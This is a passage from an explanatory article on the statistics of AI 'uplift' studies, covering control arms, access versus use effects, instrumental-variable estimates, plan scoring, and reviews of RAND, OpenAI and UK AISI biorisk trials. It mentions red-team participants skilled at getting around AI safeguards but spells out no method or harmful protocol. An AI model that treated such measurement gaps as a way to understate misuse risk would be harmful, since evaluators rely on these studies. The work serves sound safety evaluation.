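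- Bad actors know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it with little difficulty.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Suppose that only 40% of potential attackers know that last year's models can help them, and the rest use the old internet. Their average success rate is 9% (40% of them at 15% and 60% at 5%). If a new model were so famous that everyone tried it, the rate would rise to 18%, an uplift of 9 points. A trial whose control arm receives last year's models and is told to use them would measure an uplift of only 3 points. The right control condition for this decision is what people would actually use without the new model, which may be worse than the best model on the market.

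Paskov and colleagues distinguish between a control condition and a baseline, which are often confused in this debate. A control condition is the comparison group inside one study, while a baseline is a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A trial with three arms could serve both purposes. The first arm would have the internet with AI blocked, the second would have the internet and last year's models, and the third would have all of that plus the new model. Researchers could then report both the total uplift and the part that the new model adds, using people recruited at the same time. The extra arm costs money, and the part added by the new model would still be hard to measure, but researchers could still detect the total uplift when that part is too small to detect.

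### A person, a person with AI, and an AI alone

So far, every comparison has been between people with different resources. Researchers evaluating AI models often have the AI do the task by itself instead, and compare its score with a human score. Treating a person alone, a person with AI, and an AI alone as three separate systems helps show how this differs from uplift.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical framework for comparing decisions made by a human alone, a human with AI, and AI alone. They applied it to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge had to choose between cash bail and release without a deposit. The judge saw a risk-scoring formula's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. A decision counted as correct if it released someone who would not commit a new crime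 if released, or imposed cash bail on someone who would.

When a judge imposes bail, researchers cannot see what the person would have done after release without it, so nobody can tell whether it was necessary. Researchers therefore cannot calculate either error rate for needless bail, but they can calculate the difference between the two. Suppose the results for 100 cases in each arm were as follows.

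| Outcome | Judge alone | Judge with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 60 | 63 |
| Released, new crime | 15 | 14 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 23 |

Because the two arms were randomized, they contain on average the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. The judge with the formula released three more of these people, and so imposed needless bail on three fewer. The formula also led to one fewer release followed by a new crime. It therefore prevented four errors per 100 cases, even though the total number of errors in either arm is unknown. This reasoning requires that the formula affect people only through the judge's decision, so those arrested must not know whether the judge saw it.

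The formula alone is harder to evaluate because a judge made the decision in every arm of the trial. If the formula recommended release but the judge imposed bail, researchers can't observe whether release would have been a mistake. They can only calculate a range for the difference between the formula and the judge, and the range widens as such disagreements become more common.

In the real data, seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve accuracy. The formula alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, a language model tested on the same cases. These interim results illustrate the method, but they come from a single county and mostly concern a simple formula. They do show that influencing a person's decisions is different from improving them, and that only comparing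 the judge alone with the judge using the formula measures the improvement.

An uplift study compares people with AI to people without it. It can't determine what the AI would have achieved alone, because participants ignore some of its advice and nobody sees where that advice would have led. For written tasks, researchers can also test the AI alone by giving it the questions directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, gave novices benchmarks that can also test models on their own, including a set of virology questions. Researchers can't do this for laboratory work, because someone has to handle the samples. Having a participant follow the AI's instructions exactly would still test a person with AI, though one who behaves differently from most users.

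Comparing an AI alone with human experts can indicate whether the AI could take over an expert's work, and a high score for the AI is a good reason to run an uplift study. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) calls for better measurement of the human side of such comparisons. But even a perfect measurement of the experts would not give an estimate of uplift, because no one in the comparison uses the AI.

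Suppose an AI answers 70% of questions correctly, experts answer 50% and novices answer 20%. Novices who copied every answer from the AI would gain 50 percentage points, and novices who ignored it would gain nothing. Those who accepted only its wrong answers would do worse than they did without it. The AI's 20-point lead over the experts is compatible with all of these results.

In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues chose models that had done well on relevant biology benchmarks, where leading models had outperformed experts. Even so, novices with access to those models did not complete the core tasks more often than novices without access.

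## Having access to AI versus using it

People who receive an AI system may ignore it, and people who are supposed to work without one may use one anyway. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve in writing and randomly assigned who had access to a built-in chatbot. Of those given access, 84% used it. In the control group, an estimated 13% used AI despite instructions not to consult outside sources.

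When this happens, "uplift" can refer to either of two effects:

- The **effect of access** is the effect of assignment to the AI system, whether or not people use it. It is also known as the intention-to-treat effect.
- The **effect of use** is the effect among people who use the system if they get it and would not use AI otherwise. Statisticians call these people compliers, and the effect the complier average causal effect.

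Published definitions of uplift studies cover both access to AI and use of it. Kelly and colleagues refer to the effect of "AI access or use". Paskov, Wei and colleagues' *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), another paper on their 16 interviews, refers to "access to and/or use of" an AI system. A study can meet either definition without making clear whether it estimates the effect of access or of use.

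The effect of having access to AI can differ greatly from the effect of using it. In an invented trial with 100 people in each arm, 16 succeed in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm. Sixty people in the AI arm use the tool, and nobody in the control arm uses AI. The effect of access is 16% − 10% = 6 percentage points, but the effect of use is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points.

### Comparing users with non-users

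Even in a randomised trial, participants choose whether to use the AI, so comparing users with non-users does not measure the effect of using it. The table shows two versions of the invented trial. In one, those who ignore the tool are mostly weak participants, who may have lost interest in the task. In the other, they are mostly strong participants, who don't need help.

| | Weak participants ignore the AI | Strong participants ignore the AI |
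|---|---|---|
| Success among users in the AI arm | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 8 of 60 (13.3%) |
| Success among non-users in the AI arm | 2 of 40 (5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Success in the control arm | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Users minus non-users in the AI arm | 18.3 points | −6.7 points |
| Users minus the whole control arm | 13.3 points | 3.3 points |
| **Effect of use** | **10 points** | **10 points** |

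The last row compares people who used the AI with people in the control arm who would have used it. Because assignment was random, about 40 people in the control arm would have ignored the tool. In the first version, about two of them succeed, as in the AI arm, because the tool makes no difference to people who ignore it. The other 60 controls therefore have eight successes, while the 60 users in the AI arm have 14. Six extra successes among 60 people is a gain of 10 percentage points. The same reasoning gives 10 points in the second version, even though the AI's users do worse than its non-users there.

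Comparing heavy users with light users estimates neither the effect of having access to AI nor the effect of using it, because everyone in the comparison has access and uses the AI. People also choose how much to use it. Someone who is stuck may send 50 messages and fail, while a more capable person sends three and succeeds. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that heavier AI use did not predict success in cell culture, but this doesn't show that the AI didn't help.

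### Per-protocol analysis

Comparing users with the whole control arm is a per-protocol analysis, which keeps only the people who followed the study plan, meaning those in the AI arm who used AI and those in the control arm who did not. In the invented trial, this removes the 40 people in the AI arm who ignored the tool, but keeps the people in the control arm who would have ignored it too, because nobody can identify them. The two groups are then no longer alike, and the estimate is 13.3 or 3.3 points depending on who ignored the tool. Adjusting for traits such as prior experience helps only if those traits explain who uses the AI.

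Hong and colleagues' comparison of participants with full attendance is also a per-protocol analysis, but it selects them by attendance rather than AI use, so it does not estimate the effect of using AI either.

The same bias arises when researchers remove control participants who broke the rules. Some people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed monitoring the control arm for AI use and removing violators. Others proposed an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. If the people who find a way around the block are the most resourceful, removing them leaves a weaker control arm and exaggerates the uplift. Researchers can still use the admissions to estimate how many controls used AI, while keeping everyone in the analysis.

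### Dividing by the difference in use

*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out the assumptions under which calculations like the one that gave 10 points estimate the average effect among compliers.

So far, being in the AI arm and using AI have counted as the same thing in the notation for potential outcomes. They now need separate symbols. Let *Y*(1) be a person's result if they use AI, and *Y*(0) their result if they don't. Let *U*(1) be 1 if the person would use AI when placed in the AI arm, and 0 if not. *U*(0) records in the same way what they would do in the control arm. If assignment affects results only through use, the average difference between the arms is the average, over everyone, of

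[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] × [*U*(1) − *U*(0)]

The first bracket is the person's gain from using AI, and the second is the change in use that assignment causes. There are four possibilities:

| Uses AI in the AI arm | Uses AI in the control arm | *U*(1) − *U*(0) | Contribution to the effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | The person's gain from AI |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | Nothing |
| No | No | 0 | Nothing |
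| No | Yes | −1 | The person's gain, subtracted |

If nobody belongs in the last row, the effect of access is the share of compliers multiplied by their average gain. The share of compliers is also the difference in use between the two arms. Dividing one by the other leaves the average gain:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

In the invented trial, the estimated effect of using AI is 6 ÷ 0.60 = 10 percentage points. If 10% of the control arm also used AI and the success rates were the same, the estimate would be 6 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 12 points. Ten of the 60 users in the AI arm would then have used AI in either arm, so the six extra successes would come from the other 50.

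This is an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is random assignment, which changes how many people use AI and is assumed to affect results only through that use.

Angrist and Imbens, in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (1995), apply the same method to schooling, using birthdays instead of a lottery. American children born early in the year started school at an older age, so they could leave at 16 with less schooling. Among men born in the 1920s, those born in the first quarter of the year had 0.176 fewer years of schooling than those born in the fourth quarter, and earned 0.94% less per week. Dividing the earnings gap by the schooling gap gives a return of 5.3% for each year of schooling. This figure applies only to the small group of men whose schooling depended on their birthday. Nobody can identify these men individually, because that would require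 knowing how long each man would have stayed in school with a different birthday.

An estimate of the effect of use is limited in the same way, because it doesn't measure what AI would do for the 40 people who ignored it. In the first version of the trial, two of these people succeeded without it. The trial's results are compatible with AI making all 40 succeed, in which case the effect of everyone using it would be 44 points, and with AI making all 40 fail, in which case the effect would be 4 points.

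Dividing the effect of access by 60% to estimate the effect of use also adds no evidence. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of access runs from about −3.3 to 15.3 points. Assuming the 60% is exact, the interval for the effect of use runs from about −5.5 to 25.5 points. The division increases the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor, and both intervals include zero.

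### What the division does to a real trial

Cruces and colleagues report the effect of access to the chatbot, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among participants with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. They note that researchers could also estimate the effect of use, with assignment as the instrument. The arms differed in AI use by about 70 percentage points in both education groups, so dividing the access effects by 0.7 gives effects of use of about 1.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. The less educated group gains about one and a half times as much on either measure.

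These figures depend on how many controls used AI, which is hard to measure. The experiment's software saved participants' answers every minute and recorded when they left the page. The team checked the answers of controls who had left the page for emojis, bullet points and fragments of chatbot conversation, and found direct signs of AI use in 6% of the control arm. A further 7% had sudden jumps in word count like those of chatbot users in the AI arm. These checks could wrongly flag someone who pasted in a draft from a word processor, and could miss someone who consulted a chatbot on their phone without leaving the page.

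If we count only direct signs of AI use, the difference in use between the arms is 78 percentage points, and the effect of use is 1.28 times the effect of access. If we count all the suspected cases, the ratio is 1.41. If, on top of these, another 10% of the control arm used AI undetected, the ratio would be 1.64.

Cruces and colleagues call their estimates conservative because AI use in the control arm makes the effect of access look smaller than it would against a control arm with no AI. That description is reasonable when the claim is that AI helps people, but in a study of misuse, underestimating the effect makes a dangerous system look safer than it is.

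One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, where patients in the control arm usually can't obtain the drug. The interviewees' remedies include restricted laptops, blocked websites, and keeping the two arms apart. Paying for good results makes participants behave more like motivated attackers, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

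### Where the assumptions come under strain

The first assumption is that assignment affects results only through use. Participants know whether they have an AI system, which can change how hard they try. If being in the AI arm raised everyone's chance of success by 1 point, even for those who never opened the tool, only 5 of the 6 points in the invented trial would come from use. The true effect of use would be 5 ÷ 0.60 = 8.3 points, but the formula would still give 10. The error grows as use falls. If only 20% of the AI arm used the tool, the same 1-point effect would add 5 points to the estimate.

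The effect of access does not have this problem, because it includes everything that assignment changes. Whether it should include people's expectations depends on the study's purpose. Paskov and colleagues point out that expectations can be seen as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI.

Training can also break the assumption if only one arm receives it. In the Argentine experiment, only the AI arm had a tutorial on how to use the chatbot. The team kept the practice exercise simple and unrelated to the main task, so the tutorial probably had little effect of its own. A longer course that also taught people to break a problem into steps could help even those who then ignored the AI, and the formula would count this gain as an effect of using the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that studies can avoid many such problems by training both arms.

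In shared laboratories and classrooms, people who ignore the AI may learn from those who use it. People in the control arm may also use a different AI system from the one under study. In a misuse study, for example, they might use a public chatbot that refuses some requests, while the AI arm has a model without those safeguards. People who would use AI in either arm then get a better system in the AI arm. This adds to the difference in success between the arms but not to the difference in AI use, so the formula includes their gain in the estimated effect on compliers.

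The other assumption is that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned. Angrist and Imbens show that without it, the arms could have the same average result even though the treatment helps everyone. In an uplift study, this would happen if 40% of people used AI only when given it and gained 10 points, while 20% used it only when denied it and gained 20 points. The average effect of access would be 4 − 4 = 0 points. Someone might defy their assignment in both arms if they dislike the study's system, which records every message, but would secretly use their personal chatbot in the control arm. Such people are probably rare, but researchers cannot check directly because they see what each person does in only one arm.

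### How much use counts as use

The formula divides people into users and non-users, but someone who asks one question and someone who works with AI for weeks both count as users. The amount of use required to count as a user can change the estimate a great deal. In another invented example, 40% of the AI arm never use the tool, 30% use it for one session and 30% for two. Nobody in the control arm uses AI, and the effect of access is again 6 points.

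| What counts as use | Share of the AI arm | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| At least one session | 60% | 10 points |
| Two sessions | 30% | 20 points |

If the first session adds 9 points to a person's chance of success and the second adds 2, people who had one session gained 9 points and people who had two gained 11. The average gain over all users is 10 points, so the estimate in the first row is correct for this mix of users. A stricter definition of use, as in the second row, exaggerates the effect. It gives 20 points because it treats people who had one session as if AI had done nothing for them and credits their gains to people who had two.

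Researchers can avoid a cut-off by dividing the effect of access by the difference in average use. The AI arm averaged 0.9 sessions per person, so the estimate is 6 ÷ 0.9 = 6.7 points per session. Angrist and Imbens prove that this figure is a weighted average of the gains from each successive session, with each session weighted by the share of people who took it because of their assignment. Here, 60% of people took a first session and 30% took a second, so the first session's 9-point gain counts twice as much as the second's 2-point gain. Researchers cannot tell from the average that the second session added little, or use it to predict the gain for someone who uses AI for ten sessions.

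Recording how much each participant uses AI also lets researchers partly check the assumption that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned. If the assumption holds, the share of people reaching any given amount of use should be at least as high in the AI arm as in the control arm. A larger share of heavy users in the control arm would be evidence against it.

### Using the system well

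The effect of skilled use is the difference between the result a person would get by using the AI skilfully and the result the same person would get without it. Neither of the previous two effects measures this. To estimate it, researchers need to define skill, for example as a set amount of training or a passing score on a test of AI use, because there is no natural upper limit to how well someone can use an AI.

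STREAM draws on interviews with practitioners, many of whom found that participants in the AI arm used the system less than researchers had expected. Some also saw participants rely on it too much and forget they could also search the internet. Most thought that studies of a model's maximum capability should train participants or recruit people who already know how to use such tools. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI models working alone often outscored the novices they were assisting, which suggests that those novices could have got more help from them.

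If few participants are skilled at using AI, assigning access cannot measure the effect of skilled use, so a trial has to change the skill itself. Suppose a new AI arm takes a course in using AI, after which 95 of its 100 members use the tool and 29 succeed. Compared with the earlier control arm, the effect of access is 19 points and the effect of use is 19 ÷ 0.95 = 20 points, twice the earlier estimate of 10. But if the course would also have raised success in the control arm from 10% to 13%, the AI added only 16 points, and the effect of use is about 17. The increase from 10 to 17 is still not purely a gain in skill, because the course also led another 35 people to use the tool, and they may benefit more or less than the original 60.

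How much skill matters probably depends on the task. In chat logs from the Argentine experiment, better-educated participants used the chatbot somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts. But people who drew heavily on it scored well even when they put little effort into the task themselves. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is again weak evidence of cause. Still, it would make sense for heavy use to raise scores without much effort, because the chatbot already had the report that participants needed to analyse and could draft the email they had to write. Laboratory work leaves more room for skill to make a difference, because someone has to recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand.

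People's skill with AI also changes over time. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies often conflate how well people perform with AI now with how well they would perform if a company released the model and people spent the next few years getting better at using it. The researcher said the second is often what matters for safety. The interviewee from an AI company thought that a complete novice might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of learning about generative AI. A few hours of training before a trial cannot reproduce that much learning. Recruiting experienced users comes closer, but they may differ from other people in ways besides experience.

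### Attackers and release decisions

A determined attacker will use the tool, so the 40% of volunteers who ignored it have little bearing on what such a person could do. The effect of use is therefore more relevant than the effect of access, and the effect of skilled use is more relevant still, because an attacker with months to practice can learn what works. If a developer requires extra safeguards at an uplift of 8 points, the 10-point effect of use would trigger them but the 6-point effect of access would not.

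Determined attackers also keep trying. As a rule of thumb, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests that the number of people in the AI arm should be about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker stops using the AI after a failed attempt. An attacker with a 10% chance of stopping after each failure would make ten attempts on average if none succeeded, so the AI arm should have about ten people. If the chance were 2%, it should have about 50. The rule treats ten people trying once as equivalent to one person trying ten times, which is doubtful because one person can learn from failure but can also repeat the same mistake. The rule is also meant for observing what might happen with AI, and an arm of ten people would be far too small to estimate the difference from a control arm.

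The effect of access is the better guide for a casual attacker, who might try a chatbot and lose interest, provided that people in the study are about as likely to use the AI as people outside it. Participants may well be more likely to use it, because researchers pay them, set aside time for the task and give them the tool. If only 30% of casual attackers would use the AI and those who did gained 10 points, like the users in the trial, the effect of access for this group would be 3 points rather than 6.

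Release decisions concern access, because a developer can decide who gets a model but not who uses it. The relevant effect is that of access on people who might cause harm, which depends on their rates of use and levels of skill. Suppose there are 1,000 such people. Of these, 900 are casual, and 20% of them use the AI, which raises those users' chance of success by 10 percentage points. The other 100 are determined, and all of them use it and gain 20 points. Releasing the model would produce 18 extra successes in the casual group and 20 in the determined group. Access would therefore raise the overall success rate by 3.8 points, with more than half of the increase coming from a tenth of the people.

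If, a few years later, 60% of the casual group used the same model and gained 20 points, the total would rise from 38 extra successes to 128. The effect of access would have more than tripled without any change to the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repeat the study and restrict access as people's skills improve, but one that publishes the weights has to allow for that improvement before release.

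## Chance of success versus quality of a plan

The harm a release would add depends on how many more attacks would succeed. No trial can measure that directly, because researchers cannot let participants carry out an attack. Instead, they measure an earlier endpoint, such as the quality of a written plan, and must then judge how much an improvement would raise the chance of real harm.

### From correct answers to a finished sequence

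The table lists six endpoints, starting with the one furthest from harm. The last column gives what researchers must assume to treat a gain on one endpoint as a gain on the next.

| Endpoint | What it measures | Assumption needed to move closer to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to test questions | Knowledge of separate facts and problems | People know which facts they need and can combine them |
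| Graded plan | How good experts think a whole plan is | The plan is detailed enough to follow |
| Written protocol judged feasible | Whether the instructions for a procedure include everything essential | The rest of the project is equally sound |
| Expert's stated probability of success | How often an expert believes such a plan would work | The expert's belief matches reality |
| Completed step | Whether a person did one part of the work by hand | AI also helps with the parts that stop most people |
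| Completed sequence | Whether a person did every part in order | The harmless task resembles the real one, and an attacker can get the materials and avoid detection |

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' tests, argues that a model with low scores on test questions probably adds little risk, while high scores are ambiguous. For one set of questions, for example, the designers put errors into published laboratory protocols and asked AI systems to find them. An attacker could use the correct published version, so it is unclear how much a model that finds the errors would help.

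Experts can estimate a plan's chance of success directly, but nobody can check their estimates. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected such estimates alongside ratings of accuracy and completeness, and described the experts' judgements as "projective rather than empirically grounded". If experts give two plans a 20% and a 30% chance of success, but the plans would work 2% and 3% of the time, an estimated gain of 10 percentage points is really a gain of 1 point.

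When researchers measure whether people complete a step, they observe what people can do instead of judging what they wrote. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, for example, tested people with no laboratory experience on a single common but complex procedure. How much a gain on one step matters to a whole project depends on the other steps. Suppose people complete each of three steps 90% of the time and a fourth step 2% of the time. If the steps are independent, about 1.5% of people finish the project. If AI made the three easy steps certain, 2% would finish. If it instead raised success on the hard step to 20%, nearly 15% would finish.

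Someone who completes the whole sequence of tasks is still some way from causing harm. Epoch AI points out that physical trials can overestimate uplift if the task is too simple, or if researchers supply a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to get. Trials can also underestimate uplift, because real attackers may have more time and determination than volunteers.

### Why a higher score may not mean a higher chance

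Suppose a plan with a fatal error almost never works, and graders give every such plan at most 6 out of 10. This invented example shows how the chance of success might then depend on the score.

| Plan score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | About 0% |
| 7 | 1% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 9 | 30% |
| 10 | 60% |

If AI raises a plan's score from 3 to 6, the plan is much better but still fails. A rise from 8 to 9 is a third as large but adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success.

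The average score can rise while the average chance of success falls. Suppose that nine of the ten plans in the control arm score 3 and one scores 9, while all ten plans in the AI arm score 6. Suppose also that the plan scoring 9 has a 30% chance of success and the others have almost none. The mean score is then higher in the AI arm (6.0 versus 3.6), but the average chance of success is lower (about zero versus 3%). This could happen if AI helps weak participants but leads a strong one to accept a plausible mistake.

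If *p*(*s*) is the chance that a plan with score *s* succeeds, the uplift in the chance of success is

average of *p*(*s*) in the AI arm − average of *p*(*s*) in the control arm

To calculate a group's average chance of success, researchers need the score of every plan, because groups with the same mean score can have very different chances. Ten plans that all score 6 have almost no chance of success, but if five score 3 and five score 9, the mean is still 6 and the average chance is 15%. Researchers also need *p*, which they usually don't know.

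The same curve may not fit both arms. Someone who copies a protocol from a chatbot may understand it less well than someone who pieced it together from scientific papers, and so may be less able to cope when something goes wrong. A score of 8 would then mean a lower chance of success in the AI arm than in the other arm. But an attacker who still has the AI system while doing the work could ask it for help.

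The flat part of the curve may also be wrong, because people who carry out a plan can notice and correct what fails. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of finding and fixing each fatal error, and the plan works only if all of them are fixed. The chance of success is then 0.8% (0.3⁴) with four errors, 9% with two, 30% with one, and 100% with none. Improving a poor plan now helps, but going from four errors to two adds only about 8 percentage points, while removing the last error adds 70.

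### Ratios and averages of scores

A rise from 3 to 6 on a ten-point scale does not show that a plan became twice as good, because the scale's starting number, 1, is arbitrary. If graders had used the same criteria and numbered the scale from 0 to 9, the scores would have been 2 and 5, a ratio of 2.5. Similarly, a rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number of degrees, but in Fahrenheit it is a rise from 50 to 68. The difference between two scores does not change when the zero point moves, although it still depends on how finely graders divide the scale.

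A ratio of two success rates is meaningful because a rate of zero means that nobody succeeded. Scores can be compared this way only if zero means none of the quality being measured and each point represents the same amount of it, which graders can rarely guarantee.

An upper limit on scores also limits the ratio. Epoch AI found an apparent example in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4, where the internet-only group scored 25% and one threshold for concern was five times that score, or 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, the model could never have reached the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the scale's range, so Epoch AI allows that it might have gone higher.

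Averaging the grades for different sections of a plan can hide a fatal mistake in one of them, as in this invented comparison.

| Plan | Section grades | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fatal mistake | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 1 |
| No fatal mistake | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |

The ordinary mean ranks the plan that cannot work above the one that might. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five grades, penalises uneven plans and ranks these two correctly. It still gives the unworkable plan 5.8, but only because the scale starts at 1. On a scale from 0 to 9, the plan's grades would be 8, 8, 8, 8 and 0, and its geometric mean would be zero.

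### RAND's study of attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an early randomised study of misuse, used the geometric mean as its main measure. It compared operational plans written by teams of researchers playing attackers. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three, spread over four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and one of two AI models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write their plans, with up to 80 hours per member.

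Four biology experts rated the biological feasibility of each plan, and four security experts rated its operational feasibility. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 9, on which 1 to 3 meant untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. The experts scored each plan, discussed their disagreements and then scored it again. Mouton and colleagues took the geometric mean of each plan's two ratings and called it viability. They used the geometric mean so that a plan rated 3 on both counts would rank above one rated 5 and 1, because an attack needs both parts to work.

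Mean viability was 3.52 for teams with only the internet and 3.30 for teams with an AI model. The difference of −0.22 points was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.64). Readers can use the published figures for each team to calculate the results under other ways of scoring the same 12 plans.

| Score for each plan | Internet only | With an AI model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 |
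| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 |
| Ordinary mean of the two | 3.59 | 3.38 | −0.22 |
| Geometric mean of the two (viability) | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 |
| Lower of the two | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0 |
| Share of plans rated satisfactory | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. The choice of mean barely changed the overall results, but it mattered for individual plans. One team with an AI model scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, because the team had based its operation on mistaken biological assumptions. The ordinary mean of those scores is 2.88, but the plan's viability score was 2.37.

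Mouton and colleagues looked for a "meaningful operational advantage", meaning useful information that an attacker could not readily get elsewhere, and did not present their result as an amount of uplift. They concluded that the models of the time could not help plan a biological attack. Chat logs and interviews supported this conclusion, but the scores alone were too imprecise to establish it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about −1.2 to 0.8 points, so a gain of half a point remains possible. The experts' discussions alone lowered scores by more than half a point on average.

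Differences between teams also seem to have mattered more than access to AI. Three additional teams all had AI models but different kinds of experience. Two knew little about biology or language models and received the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third team, which was skilled at getting around AI safeguards, received the highest score, 5.24, but its biology score came mainly from its members' careful reading of scientific papers. Fewer experts rated its plan, and they did not hold the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

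The result applies to models with their safeguards on, and one of the two models refused many detailed questions. It also applies only to planning. Mouton and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who noted that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

While RAND combined two ratings into one score, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported five outcomes separately. The study had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use both the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 access used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students with access used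 the standard version.

Each participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an idea to release. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored three of the outcomes from 1 to 10:

- **Accuracy**, or whether the answer included all the key steps.
- **Completeness**, or whether it included the details needed to carry them out.
- **Innovation**, or whether it contained new approaches.

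The other two outcomes were the time taken and the participant's rating of the task's difficulty. OpenAI used "uplift" to mean the difference in mean scores, so each outcome had its own uplift.

| Outcome | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 points | +0.25 points |
| Completeness | +0.82 points | +0.41 points |
| Innovation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time taken | No evidence of a reduction | No evidence of a reduction |
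| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes and tasks. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome tested. It summarised the results as "at most a mild uplift".

Whether a gain of 0.88 points is mild depends on where on the scale it occurs. In the invented curve above, it would matter little for plans that score around 5, but a great deal for plans that score around 8. OpenAI was uncertain how meaningful the gains were, so it also counted the answers that scored at least 8 for accuracy. More people with GPT-4 than without it reached this mark on nearly every task, but again the differences were not significant. Results with a pass mark of 7 were similar. In principle,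 only a 10 meant that the person would have carried out the step successfully, but on four of the five tasks too few people scored even 9 for a useful comparison.

OpenAI suggests that the gain in completeness may also partly reflect how people write. GPT-4 tends to produce long answers, while people searching the internet do not always write down every detail they find. If so, two people who know the same things could get different scores.

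The experts' 0.88 points can't be compared directly with RAND's −0.22, because a point represents a different amount on each scale. OpenAI suggests several reasons the conclusions differ, including its larger sample, its shorter tasks and its use of the research version of GPT-4.

### A protocol judged feasible

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a later result on whether protocols were feasible, rather than how good they were on average. People without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

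UK AISI scores protocols from 1 to 10 for feasibility, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. Feasibility is closer to the chance of success than a mean score is, because good writing cannot make up for a missing component. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink developed the institute's method for assessing such long answers because most evaluations consisted of short questions, and they describe it in *Long-Form Tasks*. UK AISI also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. These tests are better evidence than expert opinion alone, but they do not show that the novices who wrote the protocols could have carried them out.

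The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not multiply the chance by 4.7. Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says that AI makes non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. UK AISI does not give the two success rates next to its odds figure. A rise from 5% to 20% would fit that figure, but so would a rise from 50% to 82%, which is less than double.

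UK AISI adds that in its internal studies, novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Without a success rate for novices who had no model, this is not an estimate of uplift. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included a group without a model and found no clear advantage on the full sequence. The two results do not contradict each other, because writing a protocol is the part of the work that a chatbot can do almost entirely alone.

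### Alternatives to an average score

A pass mark turns scores into success rates, which have a true zero and can be expressed as ratios, but the mark is hard to choose. With a pass mark of 7 on the invented curve, a plan with a 1% chance of success would count the same as one with a 60% chance. A mark of 9 would separate them better, but might leave only one or two successes in each arm. Researchers can avoid relying on a single mark by reporting the share of plans at or above each score.

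Counting critical errors shows why a plan scored low. Graders list every mistake that would cause the plan to fail, and researchers report both the average number of errors and the share of plans with none. The share with none is closer to the chance of success, while the average shows improvement earlier. Both measures depend on graders finding the errors. If AI's mistakes look more convincing than people's own, graders may miss more of them in the AI arm, which would make AI seem more helpful than it is.

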